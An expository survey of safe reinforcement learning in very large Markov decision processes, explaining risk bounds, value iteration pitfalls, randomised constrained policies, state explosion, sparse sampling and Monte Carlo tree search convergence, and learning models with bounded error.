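# Safe reinforcement learning with probabilistic guarantees in very large Markov decision processes

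## Markov decision processes, risk and the limits of exhaustive checking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid certain outcomes, such as a collision, either entirely or by keeping their probability below a stated limit. Some methods only make accidents rarer in practice, while others come with a proof that the probability of an accident stays below a limit. The proofs use techniques from formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of a system from a mathematical model of it. For a small model, a computer can find the best safe behaviour by working through every situation that can arise. Many models have far too many situations for any computer to list, which makes it difficult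 to prove a limit on risk.

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), for which mathematicians have studied exact algorithms since the 1950s. An MDP has a finite set of states, a starting state s₀ and a finite set of actions. For each state s and each action a available there, it gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′, and usually a reward R(s, a). The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. This is one reason MDPs grow so large.

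A policy is a rule for acting. In its most general form, it takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each available action. Fixing a policy gives every event a definite probability. The expected reward is the average total reward over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. To keep the total finite, authors stop counting at a target state or after a fixed number of steps, or discount later rewards. The risk is the probability of ever reaching a bad state. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call a policy safe if its risk from s₀ is at most a threshold ν.

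### Computing the lowest and highest risk

Let V_min(s) be the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from state s, and V_max(s) the highest. Both equal 1 in a bad state. In every other state they satisfy the Bellman equations, where the sum runs over all next states s′:

V_min(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′)

V_max(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_max(s′)

The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, assuming that the agent then acts as safely as possible (for V_min) or as recklessly as possible (for V_max). The equations can have several solutions, because a harmless state that the agent never leaves yields only x = x, which any number satisfies, so the correct solution is the smallest one.

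If V_max(s₀) ≤ ν, every policy is safe and the agent needs no supervision, while if V_min(s₀) > ν, no policy is safe.

The standard way to solve the equations is value iteration: start with 0 for every state that is not bad, put these guesses into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Take a rover with three states: on a slope, back at base, or in a ravine. The ravine is bad, and the journey ends at the base or in the ravine. On the slope the rover can creep, which leaves it on the slope with probability 0.5, brings it to base with probability 0.4 and drops it into the ravine with probability 0.1. Or it can dash, which reaches base with probability 0.7 and the ravine with probability 0.3. Writing x for the lowest risk on the slope, the update is

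x ← min(0.1 + 0.5x, 0.3)

Starting from x = 0, this gives 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and so on. The values approach 0.2, the solution of x = 0.1 + 0.5x, and each update halves the remaining gap. V_min is therefore 0.2, twice the risk of a single creep, because a rover that stays on the slope faces that risk again. With max in place of min, the first update gives 0.3 and later updates leave it unchanged, so V_max is 0.3.

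It is hard to know when to stop updating. Suppose that creeping is much slower, so that the rover stays on the slope with probability 0.998, reaches base with probability 0.0016 and falls with probability 0.0004. The true minimal risk is still 0.2, but the first update yields 0.0004. A program that stops once an update changes the value by less than 0.001 will then report a risk 500 times too low, making the rover look much safer than it is.

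Real tools have made this kind of mistake. In *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) tested Storm and mcsta, two probabilistic model checkers, which are programs that compute probabilities and best policies over a whole MDP. On a small model built to be difficult, plain value iteration in both programs returned a minimum probability of 0.247 and a maximum of 0.500, when the true values are 1/3 and 2/3. On 80 benchmark problems that were more ordinary, it gave five wrong answers in Storm and seven in mcsta.

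Interval iteration is one sound variant of value iteration. It first merges groups of states in which the agent could circle forever, then runs a second sequence down from an upper bound and stops when the two sequences are within ε of each other. The equations can also be written as a linear program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time and, in theory, exactly. But when Hartmanns and colleagues enlarged their difficult model, every solver that used ordinary floating-point arithmetic eventually returned a wrong answer.

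### The best safe policy may need a coin

When the agent has a single aim, either the lowest risk or the highest expected reward, some policy that always picks the same action in the same state is optimal, so the agent needs neither memory nor randomness. This stops being true when the agent must maximise expected reward while keeping risk below a limit. This problem is a constrained MDP, where the limit applies to an expected cost. Here the cost is 1 if the agent reaches a bad state and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the risk.

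Suppose an agent must choose between two routes with a risk threshold ν of 0.05. The short route has an expected reward of 10 and a crash probability of 0.1. The long route earns 6 and never results in a crash. An agent that always takes the same route must take the long one and earn 6. If it instead takes the short route with probability p, its risk is 0.1p and its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p. The threshold allows p up to 0.5, so the best safe policy takes each route with probability 0.5 and has an expected reward of 8.

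The threshold applies to the policy's overall crash probability, calculated before the coin toss. Half of the trips still carry a crash probability of 0.1, twice the threshold, and the agent knows which ones as soon as the coin lands. A stricter requirement that every trip respect the threshold would limit the reward to 6.

A policy can use memory instead of the coin. Suppose that the agent passes a traffic light before the fork, that the light is red or green with equal probability, and that the state at the fork does not include its colour. A policy that remembers the colour and takes the short route only after green also earns 8. Conversely, Chakraborty, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2023) note in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* that randomness can sometimes help a policy without memory to imitate one that has it.

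History also affects which actions are acceptable. An agent might face two forks in a row, each with a short route that crashes with probability 0.05, while ν stays at 0.05. It may then take the short route at the second fork only if it took the long one at the first, although it is in the same state either way. Heck and colleagues give an example with the same structure. This dependence on history causes much of the difficulty in designing shields, the components that block an agent's unsafe actions.

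For small models, existing tools solve constrained problems directly. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) model a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. They use Storm to compute the greatest expected number of rounds among all policies that win with probability at least 0.6. The constraint is strict, since the highest possible winning probability is about 0.63, and this maximum is lower than the 22.3 expected rounds possible without it.

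### Why states multiply

The orchard game also shows how quickly an MDP grows. With two fruit trees and two pieces of fruit on each, the model has 90 states. The full game, with four trees and four pieces on each, has about 22,500. In the smaller version, each tree can hold 0, 1 or 2 pieces, so the two trees have 3² = 9 combinations. The four trees in the full game have 5⁴ = 625. The position of the raven and the last throw of the die multiply these numbers.

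A system of n components, each with k possible values, has kⁿ combinations of values. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) applies this to an agent that shares a map with other moving agents. If the map has V locations and there are m other agents, their positions and the agent's own have V^(m+1) combinations, and the model must also record which of the m + 1 agents moves next. With 50 locations and three other agents, that makes 50⁴ × 4 = 25 million states, which a model checker can still manage. If the agent also earns a reward the first time it uses each of 40 roads, the state must record which rewards remain, which multiplies the total by 2⁴⁰, to almost 3 × 10¹⁹.

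The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) reports that the complexity of checking a fixed property is polynomial in the size of the MDP. However, the number of states explodes, and *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that the model then no longer fits in memory and the numerical methods become intractable.

Chakraborty and colleagues wrote in 2023 that probabilistic model checkers typically handle up to about 10⁸ states. They compare this with Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pills in a maze and avoids ghosts. On a grid of only 21 by 9 squares, the game has about 10¹⁶ states. Storing one eight-byte number per state takes 0.8 gigabytes for 10⁸ states and 80 million gigabytes for 10¹⁶.

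Later measurements are consistent with the older figure, though they concern particular problems and do not establish a new general limit. In *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues compared programs on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. They excluded 25 benchmark models that every program either failed to build within 30 minutes or did not support. Storm's standard engine built 202 of the remaining 204. The same report covers stochastic games, which are MDPs with more than one player. The largest game that any tool solved, with 8 gigabytes of memory and a ten-minute limit, had 17 million states. Only one program solved it, using a compressed representation and plain value iteration, without a guarantee of accuracy.

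Harder questions can be checked only on smaller models. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) deals with properties that compare several runs of a system. Its tool needed around 35 minutes for a model with 2 million states, of which the calculation took less than one minute and building the model took the rest. With over 4 million states, the tool ran out of time while still building the model. When the transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals, memory is again the common bottleneck, according to *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), whose largest test models had tens of millions of transition probabilities. Its tool solved the largest in 30 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 1,235 seconds for the model checker PRISM, but graphics cards usually have less memory than the main system.

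Compression can help a great deal when a model is regular. A decision diagram stores a large table as a graph in which repeated parts appear only once, and Volk and colleagues use one to reduce the orchard game's 44,954 transitions to 946 nodes. The 10⁸ figure is therefore not a fixed limit. Yet Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *UMB*, report that model checkers still very often list every state and transition in memory. Even if a tool could handle models a hundred times larger than the 2023 figure, the small Pac-Man grid would still be a million times too large.

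One way to make checking feasible is to compute only the risk and leave out of the model whatever does not affect it. In Pac-Man, whether a ghost catches the player does not depend on which pills remain, and Chakraborty and colleagues point out that dropping the pills reduces the number of states from 10¹⁶ to 10⁷. A model checker can then compute the risk of each move, but not the best score, because the score depends on the pills.

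### Four kinds of guarantee

Authors use the word "safe" for at least four different promises, and the two-route example separates them.

Certain safety means that the agent never reaches a bad state, so ν = 0. Proving it requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. To meet this requirement, the agent must take the long route, which earns 6. Certain safety is the strongest guarantee, but it is often impossible to achieve. On the rover's slope, for example, every action can end in the ravine.

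The coin-tossing policy offers a reward of 8 with risk at most ν, provided the model is known. The proof depends on the accuracy of the model's probabilities, and even a modest error in them can outweigh the policy's benefit. In the orchard game, Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The highest winning probability that the players can guarantee then drops from 0.63 to 0.43.

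If the crash probability is unknown, it has to be estimated from data, and the guarantee becomes that the risk is at most ν with confidence 1 − κ. Suppose 1,000 test drives on the short route produce 100 crashes. With κ = 0.01, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) gives an upper bound of about 0.148 on the true crash probability. A cautious agent then takes the short route with probability 0.05/0.148, or about 0.34, and earns 7.35, which is 0.65 less than it would earn without the uncertainty from limited data. Here ν is the allowed risk of a crash on a trip, and κ is the allowed probability that the test drives were misleading. If they were misleading, the limit on risk may be false, so the overall probability of a crash on a later trip can be as high as ν + κ.

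Convergence in the limit is a weaker guarantee that, with unlimited experience or computing time, the agent's behaviour approaches the best safe policy and its reward approaches 8. It need not limit the risk even after a million trips, and an agent that learns by driving may crash many times in the process.

### Why a large penalty is not enough

No fixed penalty for crashing makes the fair coin the unique best choice. Suppose the agent loses C from its reward whenever it crashes and then maximises reward as usual. The short route is worth 10 − 0.1C and the long one 6. If C is below 40, the agent always takes the short route, with twice the permitted risk. If C is above 40, it always takes the long route and gives up a quarter of the reward it could safely have had. At C = 40, all mixtures of the two routes are worth the same, including always taking the short route.

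A large enough penalty C does limit risk under further assumptions. If total rewards lie between 0 and G, a policy that is exactly optimal for the penalised reward has a risk of at most V_min(s₀) + G/C. If its risk were higher, switching to the safest policy would reduce the expected penalty by more than it could reduce the expected reward. Using this bound requires knowing G and V_min(s₀) and proving that the policy is optimal. That proof is the hard part, and the penalty does not provide it. No finite penalty rules out a crash entirely, because a large enough reward can always outweigh it.

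A penalty in effect determines how much extra reward justifies a given increase in risk. In Chakraborty and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, a player earns 10 points for a pill and 500 for a win, and loses 500 for being caught. For a player who would otherwise certainly win, an extra percentage point of risk lowers the expected score by about 10 points, the reward for one pill. None of these numbers corresponds to a threshold ν. Jansen and colleagues also cite a 2019 result that adjusting rewards cannot in general capture constraints written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

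Moreover, a learning agent can respond only to penalties it has received. If an action causes a crash once in a million attempts and the agent has tried it 10,000 times, there is a 99% chance that it has never crashed this way. Its estimate of the action's value is then the same whether the penalty C is 500 or 500 million.

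## Planning from sampled futures, from 2002

An agent in a very large MDP only needs a good action for its current state, not a policy for every state. It can look for that action by simulating possible futures. This requires a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state, drawn with the model's probabilities. A simulator for Pac-Man can be written from the game's rules alone, even though the game has 10¹⁶ states.

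### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the work per decision need not depend on the number of states at all. Their algorithm builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. For each of the k available actions it calls the simulator C times, which gives kC successors. It does the same from each successor, and continues to depth H. Then it works backwards. States at the bottom get the value 0, and a state with h steps left gets

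V_h(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ · (average of V_{h−1}(s′) over the C sampled successors s′)]

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an action earns an immediate reward of 2, γ is 0.9, and three sampled successor states have values 1, 4 and 7, which average 4, the action is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6. The agent takes the best action at the root, discards the tree and builds a new one from the next state.

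By the theorem, for any margin ε there are values of C and H, independent of the number of states, for which this agent's expected discounted reward is within ε of the best possible from every state. The algorithm only uses averages, and a hundred samples can give a fair estimate of an average even though they are too few to describe a distribution over a million successors. The probability that one average is off by more than λ shrinks exponentially as C grows, while the number of averages in the tree grows only as a power of C, so a large enough C makes all of them accurate with high probability. Discounting limits how much the errors accumulate. If the values at one level are within α of the truth, those one level up are within γ(λ + α), and the error at the root is at most λ/(1 − γ) + γ^H · G, where G is the largest possible total reward.

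The tree's size grows as (kC)^H. With k = 4 actions, C = 100 and H = 10, it has 400¹⁰ leaves, or about 10²⁶. A computer that generated a billion leaves per second would need more than three billion years to make one decision. The tree used in the proof is far larger. If γ is 0.9, rewards are at most 1 and ε is 1, a tenth of the largest possible discounted total, the theorem's formulas give H = 79 and a C of about 57 billion.

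Taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less, can reduce the running time to its square root, and merging copies of the same state helps when few states are reachable. But no algorithm that accesses the MDP only through a simulator can avoid exponential growth in H. To prove this, Kearns and colleagues use a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one random leaf and none elsewhere. The simulator's output doesn't indicate where the reward is until a call reaches it, so finding it takes on the order of 2^H calls. A single bad state among the leaves would be just as hard to find.

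### Looking ahead again after every step

Sparse sampling is a form of receding-horizon planning. The agent searches H steps ahead, takes only the first action of the plan it finds, observes the resulting state and searches again. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020) recall in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* that, for a large class of MDPs, exact receding-horizon planning is near-optimal even for the average reward over an infinite run, if H is large enough.

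The necessary size of H depends on the MDP, and too short a horizon can be dangerous. A planner that looks 10 steps ahead cannot distinguish a safe corridor from one in which every path ends in a crash after 12 steps. Planners can compensate by giving the states at the bottom of the tree an estimated long-term value instead of 0, but then the quality of the plan depends on those estimates.

### Monte Carlo tree search

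Sparse sampling samples hopeless actions as often as promising ones. A planner that discarded half of the actions at every level would do only about a thousandth of the work at depth 10. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári used this argument to motivate UCT, now the standard version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

MCTS grows its tree one simulated run at a time, and each run has four phases. In selection, the algorithm starts at the current state and repeatedly picks an action by a formula, letting the simulator draw the next state, until it reaches the edge of the tree. In expansion, it adds a new state there. In simulation, it follows a simple policy from that state, often random moves, to get a first estimate of the state's value. In backpropagation, it uses the run's rewards to update the averages of the states and actions it passed through in the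 tree, and adds one to their visit counts. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root.

The selection formula comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and must divide the plays between trying them all and using the one that looks best. An algorithm called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") picks the machine a with the largest value of

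x_a + √(2 ln t / t_a)

where x_a is the average payout of a so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, t is the total number of plays and t_a is the number of plays of a. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a machine's true average exceeds this sum is at most t⁻⁴.

UCT treats every state in the tree as a bandit problem of its own. In state s it picks the action that maximises

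Q(s, a) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the average total reward, from s onwards, of the runs that took a there, N(s) and N(s, a) are visit counts, and c is a constant. Actions with no visits go first.

Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times, total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and c is √2, as in UCB1.

| Action | Visits | Average reward | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
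| Left | 70 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Straight | 25 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| Right | 5 | 0.30 | 1.36 | 1.66 |

The search goes right, even though that action has the worst average, because an average over only five visits could be far off. If the run returns 0.2, the average for right falls to 0.28 and its bonus to 1.24. The search would have to get 0.2 eight times in a row before it tried going straight instead.

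Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on a sailing problem, in which a boat crosses a grid in changing wind. On grids of up to 40 by 40 squares (about 38,000 states), UCT needed significantly fewer simulator calls than two rival planners to bring the average error below 0.1. However, the values at the bottom of the tree helped UCT considerably, because they were the true optimal values with random errors of up to 10%. Value iteration had computed those optimal values beforehand, which is possible only on a small model.

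### How fast does it converge?

Kocsis and Szepesvári claimed that after n runs, the expected average reward at the root differs from the best possible by an amount of order (ln n)/n, and that the probability of choosing a wrong action tends to zero. Both claims describe what happens as n grows, but don't specify how large n must be for the search to work well.

It may have to be absurdly large. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, describe a chain of D decisions, at each of which the agent can stop or continue. Stopping at once earns (D − 1)/D, stopping one step later earns (D − 2)/D, and so on downwards. Only an agent that continues all the way to the end earns 1. Until the search has found that final reward, the average for continuing is at least 1/D below the reward for stopping, and UCT continues only if the bonus makes up the difference. If the search has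 visited the current state M times and the next state in the chain m times, this requires

√(2 ln M / m) ≥ 1/D, or M ≥ exp(m / 2D²)

For a chain of 32 decisions, 20,480 visits to the next state require about 22,000 visits to the current one, while 40,960 require 485 million. The same inequality holds at every link, so the number of runs needed is at least a tower of exponentials whose height grows in proportion to D. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof about rewards limited to between 0 and 1, and the conclusion still holds.

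This does not contradict convergence, since the tower is finite for any given D. The example is also artificial. Orseau and Munos note that in a deterministic problem, a program could avoid the trap by never returning to a finished line of play. But a user cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular problem contains such a trap.

*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) identified a more basic gap in the proof. At the bottom of the tree, repeated visits to an action give independent samples from one distribution. Higher up, the rewards depend on choices made further down, and those choices change as the search goes on. Kocsis and Szepesvári used a lemma that requires a form of independence that does not hold at these higher levels. Without the lemma, the proof does not establish the exponentially small error probabilities behind the logarithmic bonus.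 Shah and colleagues also cite a 2009 result that UCB's losses concentrate around their average only polynomially, even when the samples are independent, so it may not be possible to repair the original argument.

Shah and colleagues instead changed the algorithm's bonus to a constant times N(s)^(1/4) / N(s, a)^(1/2). After 100 visits this hardly differs from UCB1's bonus, because 100^(1/4) is 3.16 and √(2 ln 100) is 3.03. After a million visits these terms are 31.6 and 5.3, so the new rule keeps exploring much more. For a search of fixed depth H, they proved that the expected estimate at the root is within γ^H · ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2)) of the true value, where ε₀ is the largest error in the values used at the bottom of the search. This rate is much slower than the (ln n)/n claimed in 2006. At a million runs, n^(−1/2) is 0.001 and (ln n)/n is 0.000014.

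The repair does not remove the slow worst case. Coquelin and Munos had considered a bonus of the same form, with the constant set to 1. A search with that bonus needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ runs, or about 10³⁰⁸, on a chain of 32 decisions, according to Orseau and Munos's corrected formula, whereas a complete binary tree of that depth has about 4 billion leaves. The n^(−1/2) rate is compatible with such delays because it omits a factor that can depend on the depth and on the gap between the best and second-best actions.

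Shah and colleagues' 2019 proof also assumes deterministic transitions, which excludes most problems where risk matters. Their later journal version covers random transitions in an appendix, using what Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, call a "high-level reduction argument". Dam and colleagues gave an explicit algorithm for the random case and proved the same n^(−1/2) rate. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, proved a similar bound and noted that anyone who can estimate the gap between the two best actions can use it to calculate how many runs give an ε-optimal answer with a chosen probability. They illustrate this with a frozen lake of 16 squares. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) extends the corrected bonus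 to agents that cannot fully observe the state.

Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, argues that the n^(−1/2) rate is unimpressive because plain UCB1 achieves (ln n)/n if it treats each complete policy as one slot machine. But UCB1's error bound is also proportional to the number of policies, which is about 10⁶⁰² with 100 states, four actions and 10 steps, so the bound can be very large despite the faster rate. Chang's other objection is more serious for large MDPs. In the worst case, the time and memory that UCT needs depend on the number of states, which sparse sampling was designed to avoid.

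With a realistic number of runs, plain MCTS can be poor at avoiding unsafe states. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), plain MCTS won 17% of games and lost 59% on the small Pac-Man grid with four randomly moving ghosts. The rest were undecided after 300 steps. Human players lost 56%.

### Rare failures

Even a fully converged search only maximises expected reward. Suppose a shortcut earns 0.9, or 0 on the one trip in 10,000 that ends in a crash, while a detour always earns 0.8. The shortcut's expected reward is 0.89991, so a perfect planner takes it. If the risk threshold ν is 1 in 100,000, the planner exceeds it tenfold without making any error. Allowing a margin of ε adds to the problem. In Pac-Man, for example, a policy within 10 points of the best score may lose one more game in every hundred.

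Simulation may also fail to reveal the risk. If a crash has probability p, then n independent simulations all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0001 and n = 1,000 this is 0.905, so the planner sees no crash about nine times out of ten. Yet an agent that takes the shortcut 1,000 times has a 9.5% chance of crashing. To see at least one crash with 99% probability, the planner would need about 46,000 simulations of the shortcut alone. Even one crash in 1,000 simulations would not change its decision, since the average would only fall from 0.9 to 0.8991.

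Sparse sampling has the same weakness. It works because an average can be estimated without sampling every successor, but the successors it misses may be the dangerous ones. With C = 100 samples per action, a successor with probability 0.001 is missed about 90% of the time.

With a penalty of 10,000 for crashing, the detour would be better by about 0.9. But UCB1's bonus is designed for rewards between 0 and 1, and rescaling the rewards to fit shrinks the detour's advantage to 0.00009. An action's bonus falls below that only after the action has been tried more than five billion times.

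Several methods change what the search optimises or where it may go. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adapts the polynomial-bonus proofs to an objective that gives bad outcomes extra weight, but this does not bound their probability. Other methods impose a cost limit on the search, or restrict it with formal rules known as advice. A probabilistic model checker avoids the sampling problem because the equations for V_min include every successor, however unlikely. However, it needs the transition probabilities, which are unknown in many applications.

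## Learning a model with bounded error, from 2014

Someone who has only a simulator or a record of past runs must estimate the transition probabilities before a model checker can compute a risk. Finite data can give a range that contains each true probability with a chosen confidence, but never the exact value.

### How many samples are enough?

Suppose an action causes a crash with unknown probability p, and n independent trials produce crashes at a rate p̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

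P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to κ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/κ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, this is ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 trials. Halving ε quadruples the number, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% roughly doubles it.

The formula does not include the number of states, so if each trial is a complete run of one fixed policy, 18,400 trials are enough to estimate its risk to within 0.01 in an MDP of any size, provided every run ends. But an MDP has far too many policies to test them all this way. Estimates of the transition probabilities are more useful because they can be used to evaluate every policy.

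All of these estimates must be accurate at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of m estimates fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, so it is enough to allow each estimate a failure probability of κ/m. This changes the count to ln(2m/κ) / (2ε²). For ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, a model with a thousand transitions needs about 53,000 trials of each action in each state, and a model with a million transitions needs about 87,500. The total grows much faster because larger models also have more state-action pairs. If every action has two possible successors, a million transitions mean 500,000 pairs and about 44 billion trials.

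Replacing each estimate p̂ with the interval from p̂ − ε to p̂ + ε, cut off at 0 and 1, produces an interval MDP that contains the true MDP with confidence 1 − κ. Value iteration still works, but each update must also pick the probabilities within the intervals that make the risk as high or as low as possible. Picking the highest risk gives an upper bound on V_min, and picking the lowest gives a lower bound.

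The rover that creeps down a slope falls into the ravine with probability 0.1 per step. If each transition probability can be off by 0.01, its total risk of falling is between 0.18 and 0.22. The slower rover falls with probability 0.0004 per step, so with the same error its total risk could be almost anything from 0 to 1. Reducing the error to a tenth of that per-step probability would take more than a billion trials by Hoeffding's formula.

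### Learning while acting

In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) studied an agent that collects its own data while pursuing a goal written in temporal logic. For example, a robot might have to visit three places in order, repeatedly, without ever entering an unsafe cell. A small automaton tracks the robot's progress. Pairing its states with those of the MDP gives a larger MDP in which meeting the goal means reaching certain states. The transition probabilities still come from the original MDP, so a complicated goal does not by itself require more accurate estimates.

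The algorithm marks a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough. It merges all the unknown states into one, counts reaching that state as success, and computes the best policy for the next T steps. Either this policy is near-optimal or it has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state, where the agent learns something. After a number of steps polynomial in the size of the MDP, T, 1/ε and 1/κ, every state is known.

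Fu and Topcu prove that if every estimated transition probability is within ε/(NT) of the true one, where N is the number of states, then using the estimates changes any policy's probability of success within T steps by at most ε. The proof swaps the true probabilities for the estimated ones one step at a time. Each swap affects at most N successors by ε/(NT) each, so it changes the result by at most ε/T, and all T swaps together change it by at most ε. The best policy in the learned model can therefore fall short of the true T-step optimum by up to 2ε, because its estimated probability of success may be ε too high and that of the truly best policy ε too low. Ignoring everything after step T adds at most another ε if T is large enough, for a total of 3ε.

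In an example with eight states, T = 15 and a total margin of 0.01, this requires each probability to be accurate to within 0.000028. By Hoeffding's formula, that takes about 2.4 billion trials of each action, yet the program finished after 274,968 steps. The difference arises because the rule for declaring a state known compares the permitted error with the variance of an estimate. The width of a confidence interval depends instead on the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and much larger here. The step counts fit this explanation. Making the margin five times as large cut the number of steps to 55,321, about a fifth, whereas Hoeffding's formula predicts a twenty-fifth. The program still found the optimal policy with a margin of 0.01, and one within 0.0045 of optimal with a margin of 0.05, but the rule as written does not ensure the accuracy that the proof needs.

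The larger test was a grid of 10 by 10 cells with four kinds of terrain. It took 155,089 steps and 27 minutes, and the program spent most of that time analysing the graph of the learned model.

The method also needs a suitable T as input. Finding one can be as hard as solving the original problem, although Fu and Topcu suggest starting at 1 and increasing it. More importantly for safety, the guarantee covers only the final policy. During learning, the agent counts unknown states as success, so it will enter dangerous states, such as a ravine, to learn about them.

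### Bounds from both sides

Fu and Topcu's agent must visit every state many times. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues showed in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014) that a program can often compute a risk without visiting most states. Their main algorithm assumes that the transition probabilities are known but that the model is too large to build in full.

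For every state it meets, the algorithm keeps a lower bound L(s) and an upper bound U(s) on V_max(s), the highest risk that any policy can have. At first L is 0 and U is 1, except that both are 1 in a bad state and 0 in a state where the run has ended safely. The algorithm simulates a run from s₀, always choosing the action with the highest upper bound. It then goes back along the run and updates the bounds of each action a taken in a state s:

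U(s, a) ← Σ P(s, a, s′) · U(s′)

L(s, a) ← Σ P(s, a, s′) · L(s′)

A state's upper and lower bounds are the largest upper and lower bounds among its actions. Simulation continues until U(s₀) − L(s₀) is below ε. An action with a high upper bound is either risky or not yet well explored, and if it is not well explored, further visits lower the bound. The same idea works for V_min with the roles of the two bounds reversed.

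Both bounds are correct throughout, because an unvisited state keeps the bounds 0 and 1, which hold for any probability. If a run has a 0.001 chance of leaving the explored part of the model, the unexplored states together add at most 0.001 to the gap between the bounds, however many there are.

Brázdil and colleagues compared the algorithm with PRISM's fastest engine on four families of models. On the largest model, with 26.6 million states, PRISM took 251 seconds and the new algorithm took 2.4 seconds. On a wireless network model with 5 million states, PRISM took 83 seconds and the new algorithm took 0.4 seconds. On average, the new algorithm visited about a thousandth of the states.

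How the algorithm chooses simulated successors matters when some of them are rare. On the largest model, with one parameter set to 0.0001, the algorithm took 67 seconds when it drew successors with their true probabilities, because runs seldom reached states that were crucial for the bounds. It took 2.4 seconds when it chose the successor with the largest gap between U and L, which requires knowing which successors exist.

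### End components

The upper bounds may never converge to the true risk. Suppose an agent can move back and forth between two states, m₁ and m₂, indefinitely, or take an exit that leads to a bad state with probability 0.5 and to safety otherwise. The highest possible risk from both states is 0.5. But U(m₁) and U(m₂) both start at 1, and each stays at 1 because the other is 1. The algorithm keeps choosing to move between the two states because that appears to carry a risk of 1, and no number of updates will lower either bound.

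These two states form an end component, which is a set of states, with some of their actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other using only those actions, and none of those actions can take it out of the set. Because the agent can stay in an end component forever, the Bellman equations can have more than one solution. The lower bound rises from 0 towards the correct solution, but the upper bound may stop at a larger one.

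The remedy for V_max is to collapse the component into a single state that keeps only the actions that can leave it. This does not change the answer, because an agent inside the component can reach whichever exit it prefers with probability 1, so all the component's states have the same value. After the collapse, the only remaining action is the exit, and the upper bound drops to 0.5 at the next update. A component that contains a bad state has value 1, and one with no exit and no bad state has value 0.

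V_min is 0 in an end component without bad states, because the agent can stay there forever. For example, a rover that can wait forever on a flat ledge has a minimal risk of 0, even if every way off the ledge is dangerous. An upper bound that starts at 1 would fall only to the risk of the safest exit, so the program must detect such end components and set their value to 0.

Earlier methods searched the whole graph for end components before starting. Brázdil and colleagues search only the states that simulation has already visited, and only when a run becomes suspiciously long.

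### When the probabilities are unknown

Brázdil and colleagues also described a second algorithm, for a program that can simulate runs but doesn't know the transition probabilities. It requires an upper bound on the number of states and a lower bound, p_min, on the positive transition probabilities. They proved that it gives a PAC guarantee, but it needs far too much data to be practical. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, calculated that on a model with 272 states it would have to simulate 10³³⁸ steps before improving any bound. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, extended the 2014 work and corrected errors in it.

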